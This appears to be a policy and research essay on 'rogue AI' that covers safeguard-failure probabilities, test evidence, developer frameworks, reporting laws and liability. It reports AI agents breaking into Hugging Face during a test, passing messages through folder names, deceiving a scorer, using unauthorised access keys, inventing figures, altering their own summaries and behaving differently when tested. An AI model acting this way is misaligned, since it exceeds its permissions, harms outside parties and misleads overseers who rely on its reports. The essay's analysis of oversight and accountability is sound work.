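A rogue agent's deliberate attempt is about 870 times as likely to reach the payroll records as a mistaken command. If each happened 100 times a year, a mistake would reach the records about once in 10,000 years and a rogue agent about once in 11 years.

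The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows.

| What happens | Chance of getting past all three safeguards, per million |
|---|---|
| One try at each safeguard | 1 |
| Ten tries, but all three safeguards must fail on the same try | 10 |
| Ten tries at each safeguard in turn | 874 |
| The same, but staff notice half of the failed tries and stop the agent | 8 |
| Ten tries at each, plus a 1% chance that a shared flaw disables all three | 10,865 |

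The agent gains most of its advantage from keeping its progress between tries. If it had to start again from the first safeguard after every failure, ten tries would make it only about ten times as likely to succeed as one. The calculation also treats the tries as independent, which could make its estimate too high or too low. An agent that enters the same wrong password ten times has effectively made one try, but an agent that learns from each failure may do better than the estimate.

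Staff who catch only half of an agent's failed tries, and stop the agent each time, cut the risk by a factor of more than 100. An alert doesn't reduce the risk if staff let the agent continue. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, but the test went on.

The shared flaw affects the risk more than anything else in the table. If there is a 1% chance that one flaw disables all three safeguards, a mistaken command gets through about 10,001 times in a million, and a rogue agent with ten tries gets through only 9% more often. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that the company should look for the flaw instead of arguing about labels.

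However, this assumes that the flaw lets everything through, including a command that reaches it by chance. Many flaws help only an agent that finds and exploits them. OpenAI's package store undermined both the network barrier and the separation between agents, but an agent was unlikely to turn it into a message board by mistake. With such a flaw, the chance of an accident stays close to one in a million, while the chance of a rogue agent getting through could approach 1%.

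### What a clean test record shows

Developers can run an agent through many trials and count how often it misbehaves. If it never does, they still can't conclude that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/n.

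GPT-6 Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs after Apollo Research explained the harm such labels would do. If the runs were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 20,000, or 150 in a million similar tasks. To show that the rate was below one in a million, researchers would need about three million trials with no false labels.

Trials are often not fully independent. Suppose a developer runs ten scenarios 100 times each and sees no misbehaviour. If the trials were independent, a thousand clean results would put the rate below 0.3%. But if the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the developer has effectively tested only ten situations, and ten clean results are compatible with misbehaviour in up to 26% of new ones. Running the same ten scenarios more times would not lower that figure much.

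A further assumption is that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which may be false if it recognises the tests. If an agent recognises half of its tests and behaves well in those, only the other half provide evidence, so 20,000 clean runs count as 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the formula gives no limit on what it will do in use. A system's behaviour can differ greatly depending on whether it thinks it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4's did in the blackmail experiment.

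In its framework, OpenAI uses "sandbagging" to mean that a model performs differently in safety or capability tests than in real conditions. The company suggests finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or else assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability. It also treats any single measurement of capability as a minimum, because users may later find better ways to get results from the same model. A model that fails a test may therefore still have the capability being tested.

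Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones as evidence about an agent's propensity. One clear case of an agent breaking into a system shows that it will sometimes do so, but researchers need many realistic trials without a break-in to show that it rarely will. Incident reports are therefore worth collecting, though they can't supply a rate by themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that searched for exposed access keys while looking for earnings figures, used the keys without authorisation, and invented the figures when it still couldn't find them. In another case, OpenAI found 27 instances in which an unreleased model had altered the summaries it used to continue its work.

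The number 27 can't be converted into a rate without knowing whether the model wrote 1,000 summaries or ten million. OpenAI warned that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". The reports are still useful without a rate, because each of the six behaviours suggests a scenario that testers could add to their trials. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says the company observed all six within about six months.

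### Overlapping categories and missing ones

A company that estimates each kind of risk separately can add the results together only if no scenario is counted twice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* shows how easily double counting can happen. It traces six catastrophic risks from a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm, through an event to a consequence. In its example of weapons risk, a malicious person uses a biological design tool to produce and release a pathogen. Bioweapons also appear in its example of sudden loss of control, in which a superintelligent AI creates them and builds drones, and humanity dies out.

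The paper assigns no probabilities, but anyone who does could count the same risk twice. Suppose one team estimates a 2% chance of a pandemic involving AI, and another estimates a 3% chance of a sudden loss of control. If both figures include the same 1% chance that an AI system makes a pathogen on its own initiative, adding them gives 5%, although the combined risk is 4%.

Loss of control also overlaps with accidents. Stix and colleagues think that either misalignment or a "pure malfunction", one without misalignment, could trigger it. They expect malfunctions to remain possible even if researchers solve alignment. An assessor who adds an estimate for accidents to one for loss of control may therefore count some malfunctions twice.

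Gaps in a classification are harder to notice than overlaps, because a missing scenario doesn't make the total look wrong. The Hugging Face intrusion is one such missing scenario. The table compares it with the two closest of the six risks in *Dimensional Characterization*.

| | Cyber offence | Sudden loss of control | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person intend the harm? | Yes | It varies | No |
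| Who carries it out? | People or AI | AI | AI |
| How many agents act? | One | One | About 700 |
| What is the hazard? | A model that can carry out cyberattacks | A superintelligent AI | A model that can carry out cyberattacks |

The paper acknowledges that AI agents could conduct a cyberattack without any human involvement, yet it describes cyber offence as a misuse risk, and the pathway it gives for that risk begins with a malicious person. It also says that its six risks aren't exhaustive. But if a company gave each risk to a different team, the cyber team would look for hostile customers, the loss-of-control team would prepare for superintelligence, and nobody would be responsible for several hundred present-day agents that broke into another company during a test.

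The paper also suggests different remedies for the two risks. It proposes countering cyberattacks at several stages, by limiting what models can do, strengthening defences and reducing the damage. For sudden loss of control, it proposes acting mainly at the start, by halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Neither set of measures includes stopping a test when agents begin to leave messages for one another.

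Stix and colleagues sort events into deviations, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. This leaves a different gap, because they call anything that costs less than $1.4 billion a deviation and don't count it as loss of control. They took that figure from an American government threshold for national-level events and adjusted it for inflation. They found 40 scenarios of lost control in the 130 works they reviewed, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. None of the 12 fell below $1.4 billion. Eight were bounded, and the four strict ones all ended in human extinction.

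On this version of the scale, the Hugging Face intrusion would be a deviation unless it cost at least $1.4 billion, although it seems to fit the verbal description of a bounded loss of control. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries aren't exact, and they have a sensible reason for drawing the line, since calling every unwanted purchase a loss of control would make the term useless. But they describe some deviations as possible "canaries in the coal mine". If the team that studies loss of control leaves deviations to somebody else, it loses most of its evidence about how often agents overstep.

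A company can avoid both problems by listing scenarios before it sorts them. Each scenario then gets one probability and one team, and can have as many labels as apply. The pathogen that an AI system makes on its own initiative would be labeled both "biological" and "rogue AI" but counted only once in the total.

### How companies set their thresholds

The large developers publish frameworks that list which capabilities will lead them to add safeguards or stop work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. The thresholds depend on what a model can do, regardless of who directs it. OpenAI distinguishes misuse from misalignment only when it chooses safeguards.

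To address the risk from a malicious user, the company can argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring will catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For a misaligned model, it can argue that the model can't carry out the harm alone, that the model reliably follows human values or instructions, or that oversight and restricted permissions would prevent the harm. These arguments closely match the factors in the two risk models. For example, limiting access to trustworthy people reduces the number of willing attackers, and restricting permissions reduces a rogue agent's opportunity.

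OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse in more cases than safeguards against misalignment. A model with High biological or High cyber capability needs safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. In the framework's main table, only High cyber capability also requires safeguards against misalignment, and only for large-scale use inside the company. A model with High self-improvement capability needs only security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal use as a great improvement on the previous version. But it called the proposed safeguards against misalignment "quite concerning/inadequate", and complained that the framework doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

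The framework gives a lower status to the abilities most relevant to rogue AI, including acting for a long time without human direction, undermining safeguards, and self-replicating while resisting shutdown. OpenAI calls these "research categories", partly because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. A category must be measurable before the company tracks it as closely as biological weapons. The lower status therefore shows that the evidence is harder to get, not that OpenAI thinks rogue AI is less likely or less harmful than misuse. The framework partly makes up for this by proposing a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that can act alone for long periods and has High capability in one of the three main areas.

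Another rule makes more sense for misuse than for rogue AI. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in an area if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. A criminal whom OpenAI turns away could then use the competitor's model, so OpenAI's refusal achieves less. But if both companies run unsafe agents, the risk from one adds to the risk from the other. An assessor who applied the reasoning for misuse to rogue AI would relax a safeguard that still reduced risk as much as before.

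OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, gives loss of control its own category alongside cyber offence, weapons and harmful manipulation. The loss of control category has three tiers. At the second, a model works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. At the third, it outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, apart from the parts about self-improvement.

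The tiers mostly describe capability, so a model could move up a tier while its behaviour improved. GPT-6 Astra tried to get round refusals less often than its predecessor, but was better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. An assessor needs both facts, because a rare tendency to overstep becomes more dangerous as it gets harder to detect.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also relied on capability to set thresholds in 2025, according to Stix and colleagues. Anthropic's first threshold for AI research was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's was a model that had already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A model might reach Anthropic's threshold in a test but never reach Google DeepMind's because nobody had used it for AI research. Stix and colleagues point out that neither company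 framed these thresholds in terms of loss of control. A model that can do a researcher's job could assist a loyal employee, assist someone who stole it, or pursue an unauthorised project of its own, and Anthropic's threshold doesn't distinguish between these cases. Google DeepMind had also committed to assessing capabilities that could help a system to "undermine human control", which is closer to a threshold for rogue AI.

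These frameworks change quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that the company was also tightening network access and permissions across its research systems. These measures mostly guard against OpenAI's own agents rather than hostile customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) arranges safeguards by stage, with isolation during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. This arrangement usefully covers the period before a model has any customers, which is when the Hugging Face intrusion happened.

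### Remedies that trade one risk for another

Separate estimates can also mislead a company about the value of a safeguard. Suppose new training would cut the expected number of rogue incidents from four a year to one, but raise the expected number of misuse incidents from one to three. The team responsible for rogue AI would report three fewer expected incidents a year, but the company's total would fall by only one, from five to four.

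Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many alignment techniques involve a trade of this kind. One common technique trains a model on people's ratings of its answers to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make the model more useful to everybody, including a poisoner who wants accurate instructions. Training for harmlessness makes it less useful to the poisoner, but a small amount of further training can remove that protection while leaving the model helpful and honest.

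Another technique changes a model's internal activity directly. It can make the model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but also less honest. How much this adds to the risk of misuse depends on who can apply it. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to trick it with a carefully worded request, but changing its internal activity requires access to the model itself, which usually only the developer has. If the developer publishes the model for download or someone steals it, other people can use the technique too.

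Safety researchers often want AI systems that people can redirect after noticing a mistake, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that whoever controls such a system can also redirect it towards a crime. They also distinguish a system whose goals match its operators' goals today from one that keeps following those goals as they change. The second kind is less likely to turn against its operators, but gives them more scope to carry out a long and harmful plan.

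Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think the tradeoff between preventing rogue AI and preventing misuse is unavoidable. Training a model to behave consistently when somebody tries to trick it should reduce misuse without making the model more obedient, though it could also lock in a bad goal. Slowing a race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and making liability clear could reduce both risks, or at least reduce one without raising the other. They would therefore give governance measures like these more weight than narrow technical ones. They admit that their argument is speculative, covers only a few techniques and concerns systems much more capable than today's.

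Still, a developer can apply the same reasoning to the rent agent. The developer could train the agent to follow its user's limits more exactly, which would have helped the firm but would not stop a burglar who sets no limits. The developer could instead train the agent never to use a password that the account's owner hasn't supplied. That would have prevented the break-in at the council, and it would also hinder a customer who wanted the agent to steal.

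## How do reporting laws and safety rules define it?

Reporting laws determine which events a developer must tell the government about, whereas a developer can change its own risk categories at will. The nearest term to "rogue AI" in these laws is usually "loss of control", and Stix and colleagues found no agreed meaning for it in AI research or in other industries. Car-safety regulators use it for a skid, and drug regulators have used it for an infection that spreads unchecked. Lawmakers have differed on whether to base a legal definition on whether a person wanted the harm, what the system did, or how much damage followed.

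### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The law relies on a second term, "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage, as a committee analysis for the California Assembly notes. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

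- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what the system does and how much harm could follow, whether or not anybody wanted the harm. Of the behavior it covers, helping with a weapon is usually misuse, and evading control is close to rogue AI. An unsupervised cyberattack could be either, because a criminal might launch an agent and leave it alone, or an agent might attack on its own initiative.

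SB 53 compares the agent with a human because software can't commit a crime, so a plain list of crimes would leave out everything an agent did by itself. But these crimes depend on what the person was thinking. The OpenAI agent that spent somebody else's test coins reasoned that they were "effectively abandoned", and a person who honestly believed that might have a defence to a charge of theft. SB 53 wouldn't cover that case because the coins were worthless. In a larger case, an investigator would have to decide whether the imaginary human shares the agent's apparent beliefs or only repeats its actions. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't raise this problem because the law lists cyberattacks without the comparison.

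A critical safety incident is any of the following:

- death or injury after unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or after somebody alters or steals them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- death or injury from loss of control of a model, a phrase the law doesn't define;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

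Only the deception clause applies without any harm. Legislators narrowed some of the other categories to events that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Reporting therefore depends partly on luck. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead injured one patient by disrupting a hospital, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control within 15 days of discovering it. If the same conduct had injured no one, the state might never have learned of it.

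### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as a risk that developers must assess and reduce, alongside weapons, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. In its Frontier Governance Framework, written partly to meet the Code, OpenAI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By this description, loss of control is an outcome that can occur whatever anyone intended. Stix and colleagues note that the Code doesn't necessarily treat it as irreversible.

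A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A developer may therefore have to assess the risk that an agent will escape its control, but have no clear duty to report an escape that does no serious harm. The Next Web gives the example of OpenAI's agents, which wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki.

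OpenAI's framework, which also has to satisfy SB 53, splits the Californian list between two categories. It puts autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft under loss of control, and cyberattacks under cyber offence, which it describes largely in terms of helping malicious people. An agent that broke into another company on its own initiative could go under cyber offence because of what it did, or under loss of control because it had evaded its developer's controls.

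### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, comes closest to giving rogue AI its own legal definition. It defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as one in which an AI system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission and subverting a monitor. The definition doesn't require a minimum amount of damage.

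A company would have to report such a scenario within 15 days. It would also have to report a system that interfered with a lawful order to shut it down or hid its actions from a monitor. Unintended conduct would count if it killed at least ten people or cost at least $100 million. After any of these events, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

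This definition depends on a mismatch between the system's goal and what people intended, so it is close to a definition of misalignment. It would be hard to apply to the rent agent, which pursued the firm's own goal and had no instruction about passwords. Stix and colleagues quote a broader definition from another bill, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It includes a system that operates "beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, so it would cover the rent agent more easily. But it also includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers a chatbot that answers in French after its user has asked for English.

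The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. This kind of exception makes sense because agents sometimes attack outside targets in simulations, as GPT-6 Astra did, and a company that had to report every simulated attack might run fewer tests.

But the Hugging Face intrusion also began in a structured test. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concludes that an identical event wouldn't appear to trigger the new emergency powers, although the sponsors cited the intrusion when they announced the bill. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* gives the same interpretation. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion, so the drafters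 presumably didn't have this case in mind.

A regulator could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents got out, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. A company would probably reply that it was doing "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. SB 53's exception is narrower because it excuses deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

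The Kill Switch Act might not cover the research model behind most of the attacking agents in the intrusion, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The act applies to companies that make a technology available to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

### OpenAI's own scheme

OpenAI launched a voluntary disclosure scheme on 16 September 2026, after being criticised for not disclosing the posts on the German wiki. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company had known about the posts but didn't disclose them because they weren't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

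OpenAI's reporting scheme treats misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. An event can qualify without a culprit, a victim or any damage, even if it happens during a test. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one of the first cases, from October 2025. A model couldn't find the information it needed for a test of its ability to cite public data, so it uploaded a file to the internet and later tried to cite it. SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report of this incident, which the public learned about only 11 months later.

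Any employee can flag an incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment staff decide whether to investigate and publish it. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face intrusion would have been one of them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious events may therefore take longest to reach the public, whereas SB 53 sets its shortest deadline, 24 hours, for incidents that put lives in imminent danger.

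### The Hugging Face intrusion under each definition

| Rule | What it depends on | Does the intrusion count? | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, deception clause | What the system did, and the risk this showed | Possibly | Whether the agents deceived OpenAI or only tried to deceive a scorer |
| SB 53, other clauses | Injury, or a risk of very large harm that has materialised | Probably not: there is no known injury and no sign of $1 billion in damage | Whether smaller losses can count as harm from a catastrophic risk |
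| EU Code of Practice | The type of harm, for reporting | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Whether a break-in at another company counts, and whether the duty extends to an unreleased model |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A goal that people didn't intend | Probably not, because of the exclusion for testing | Whether the exclusion still applies once agents leave the test |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (proposed) | Departure from instructions or intended scope | The definition fits, but its purpose is to help the Department of Energy evaluate such risks | How far a system must depart from its instructions |
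| OpenAI's scheme (voluntary) | Departure from intended goals, instructions or safety constraints | Yes, as a large investigation | When OpenAI would have to publish |

The answer is least certain under SB 53. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, which is the kind of conduct the law is meant to address, but the harm was too small for most of its clauses, leaving only the one on deception. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in some of the agents' transcripts, but OpenAI says no tampering affected the logs that its monitors see. If OpenAI is right, it could argue that the agents never subverted its monitoring. A regulator could answer that the agents had already got round OpenAI's controls by passing messages through folder names, though it isn't obvious that this was deception. Even if it was, the regulator would have to show that it materially increased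 the risk of a catastrophe.

### 27 incidents or more than 80?

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company had told investigators of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents but had published 27 when the state sued, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the claim.

The larger number counts the times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, and these weren't necessarily successful attacks. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also calls them "cyber incidents", which makes all 80 sound like successful attacks. Bonta's complaint counts losses of control, yet he has dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also says OpenAI hasn't supplied the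 details his office needs to assess the incidents, so outsiders can't yet tell how serious most of them were.

OpenAI could have innocent reasons for publishing fewer incidents than it reported. Some may still be under investigation, and others may repeat behaviour it has already described. The two totals may also count incidents differently. One of OpenAI's September reports covered 27 instances of a model altering its own summaries, which could count as one incident or 27. (The match with the complaint's 27 may be a coincidence.) METR's list of 44 incidents covers several developers, yet it is much shorter than the list OpenAI alone gave to investigators.

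The company may also have avoided publishing embarrassing cases. CNA reports that the company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt's point that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm others, while those inside a laboratory can stay hidden. An OpenAI spokesman told US media that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with "misaligned model activity", according to News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Investigators could test both explanations by checking whether the unpublished cases are mostly trivial.

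### Is a separate legal category worth having?

A separate category would be useful mainly because it would cover events with no culprit and little damage. The wiki posts and the uploaded file harmed almost no one, but they show what agents do when they have no permitted way to finish a task. A regulator who hears only about injuries and billion-dollar losses will learn about this behaviour late. CNAS therefore recommends mandatory reporting that includes companies' internal models, and points to the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Moran introduced in June 2026.

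The main drawback of a definition that depends on the developer's intended goal is that companies would have a lot of control over what counts. The developer is best placed to say what it intended, but it also has the most to lose. OpenAI's staff already decide whether an event qualifies under the company's own scheme and whether it meets the legal criteria for a report. SB 53 provides some checks by letting members of the public report incidents and barring developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the public can't see the reports, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised, combined information about them.

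A broad category could also produce too many reports. OpenAI's monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra in about one in 1,600 ordinary tasks, so a company that ran a million such tasks a day would have more than 600 flags to consider. Stix and colleagues worry that "crying wolf" over minor events would make people sceptical of loss of control altogether. Companies also can't report incidents they don't notice, and Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate hearing that people often can't supervise agents in detail and that companies rely on other AI systems to do it (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

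A reporting duty based on specific acts would keep most of the benefit and give companies less discretion. For example, a law could require a report whenever an agent enters a system without the owner's permission, disables a monitor or gets out of a test environment. The council in the rent case could check its own records for unauthorized entry. Simulated attacks would stay exempt until an agent affected anything outside the test, so the exemption wouldn't cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The company would still explain whether it thought the agent was rogue, hijacked or following orders, but it would have to file the report whatever its answer.

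## Who is liable when an agent does what nobody told it to do?

Reporting a break-in doesn't determine who must pay for the damage. The council in the rent case can't recover its losses from the agent, which owns nothing and can't be sued. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) quotes Aaron Rieke, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying that lawyers will pursue companies rather than the model.

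The council could try to hold the developer or the firm liable on several legal grounds. It would have to prove something different for each, so the fact that nobody told the agent to break in matters more for some than for others.

### What the council would have to prove

In a negligence claim, the council would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and didn't take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. It wouldn't have to show that anyone intended the harm, so the label "accident" fits a negligence claim, provided the accident was foreseeable.

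The hard part is proving which precautions are reasonable. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, American law generally makes AI developers liable only if they omit a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If few developers stop their agents from entering passwords that the user hasn't supplied, the rent agent's developer can say it followed common practice. A court might still infer fault from the event itself. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior gives the example that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court could find fault without examining the software.

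Product liability depends more on the product than on how carefully the company behaved. The council would have to show that the agent is a product, that it was defective or came without adequate warnings, and that this caused the harm. The word "accident" fits these cases too, especially if something malfunctioned. American courts are still working out whether AI counts as a product. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go ahead in 2025. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would classify AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Josh Hawley's office. In the EU, a directive that takes effect in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for defective commercial AI software.

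An employer is liable for a wrong an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and instructed the employee carefully. This route to liability fits the label "rogue AI" best because it starts from a wrong the worker chose to commit, but the law doesn't treat software as an employee.

Strict liability applies to activities that stay dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with explosives or keeping wild animals. The claimant must show that the activity's special danger caused the harm, and the defendant is then liable even if it took care. Calling an agent "rogue AI" supports strict liability by likening the agent to a wild animal. Calling the harm a "structural risk" supports it too, since the claimant doesn't have to find a careless act.

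Computer-crime law mostly requires intent. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets a victim with at least $5,000 of losses sue. The law is well suited to cases of misuse. The firm's manager might have broken it if she had told the agent to get past the login page, but she only asked for public figures.

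### The bouncer and the wild animal

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* (July 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil explained why this rule doesn't cover an AI agent. Software has no legal duties, so it can't commit a wrong for which its developer could be liable.

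Weil then considers what would happen if legislators gave AI systems such duties. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm by handling him too roughly at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The rent agent resembles the rough bouncer because it used forbidden means to do the firm's work. An agent pursuing a goal it acquired in training, which its developer never intended, resembles the jealous one. Weil compares the Hugging Face agents to the rough bouncer because they were trying to get a top score on a test OpenAI had set.

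He wrote before the August reports, which found that most of the agents were mainly trying to get past a scorer. The rough bouncer is at least trying to keep order, as the nightclub wants. The agents were trying to deceive the company they worked for, more like a bouncer who fakes the attendance figures to earn a bonus. A court might still find that the deception was part of the job, but that is less clear than it seemed in July.

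The analogy also implies that the more an agent's goals differ from those its developer intended, the less likely the developer is to be liable. That would be odd, because the agent's unwanted goals come from the developer's own training, whereas a nightclub doesn't cause its bouncer's jealousy. This is a good reason not to apply the rules on employers to AI agents unchanged.

Weil prefers strict liability, which in his view exists for danger that remains after reasonable care. OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test. Weil thought these precautions weren't obviously careless, yet they failed. The intrusion is a weaker example than it was in July, because we now know that OpenAI's staff saw agents get onto the internet in May and restarted the tests after a second warning. Those facts could support a fairly good negligence case.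 But Weil's argument doesn't depend on this example, since another developer might take every known precaution and still fail to contain its agent.

Strict liability can't deter a developer from risking more harm than it could pay for. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance from the time they use a model internally, and perhaps earlier. For risks too large to insure, he suggests that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident happens.

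Suppose a test carries a one-in-ten chance of a $10 million intrusion and a one-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and the developer is worth $100 billion (the figures are invented). The disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, but the developer could pay for only a tenth of the damage, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $900 million of expected cost. To correct this, a court would have to add $9 billion in punitive damages whenever the intrusion happened, because a one-in-ten chance of paying $9 billion has an expected cost of $900 million. Courts would probably be reluctant to make such an award, since it would be 900 times the actual damage and would rest on a probability that nobody can measure well.

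Bills in Rhode Island and New York propose a simpler rule. The developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if an agent did something that would be a civil wrong for a human and neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or was negligent. In the rent case, the developer would presumably argue that the firm was negligent because it never told the agent to stop at login pages.

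### Is negligence enough?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful. Claimants would have to prove negligence in how a company tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. He accepts that negligence is difficult to prove while standards are still emerging, but thinks negligence law can improve safety, as it has in computer security.

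It should also get easier to show that a break-in was foreseeable. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, says the law is "a bit unwritten" because no AI agent had done this before. Calo adds that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but later defendants can't.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence on principle. A new model may benefit many people who never pay its developer, such as patients who get a cheaper drug. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit, so it might hold back a model that does more good than harm. Under negligence, courts can weigh the wider benefits when deciding what care was reasonable. Ramakrishnan also thinks product liability is a poor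 fit for models that a company uses only internally, which would include the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

He thinks a negligence claim should reach a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model did something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong. He would also extend the developer's duty of care to some economic losses. The council would need this extension if a court held that negligence law didn't protect it against a purely financial loss.

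This is an attractive compromise between Weil's position and Calo's. The council could rely on the log of an agent entering a stranger's password, and the developer could still try to show the jury that it had been careful. But Ramakrishnan warns that any liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks. OpenAI's technical report on the intrusion, for instance, contains much of what a claimant would want to know. Ramakrishnan concludes that regulators or neutral experts also need the power to check developers' safety work in advance.

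In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the type of AI and harm, rather than one rule for every case.

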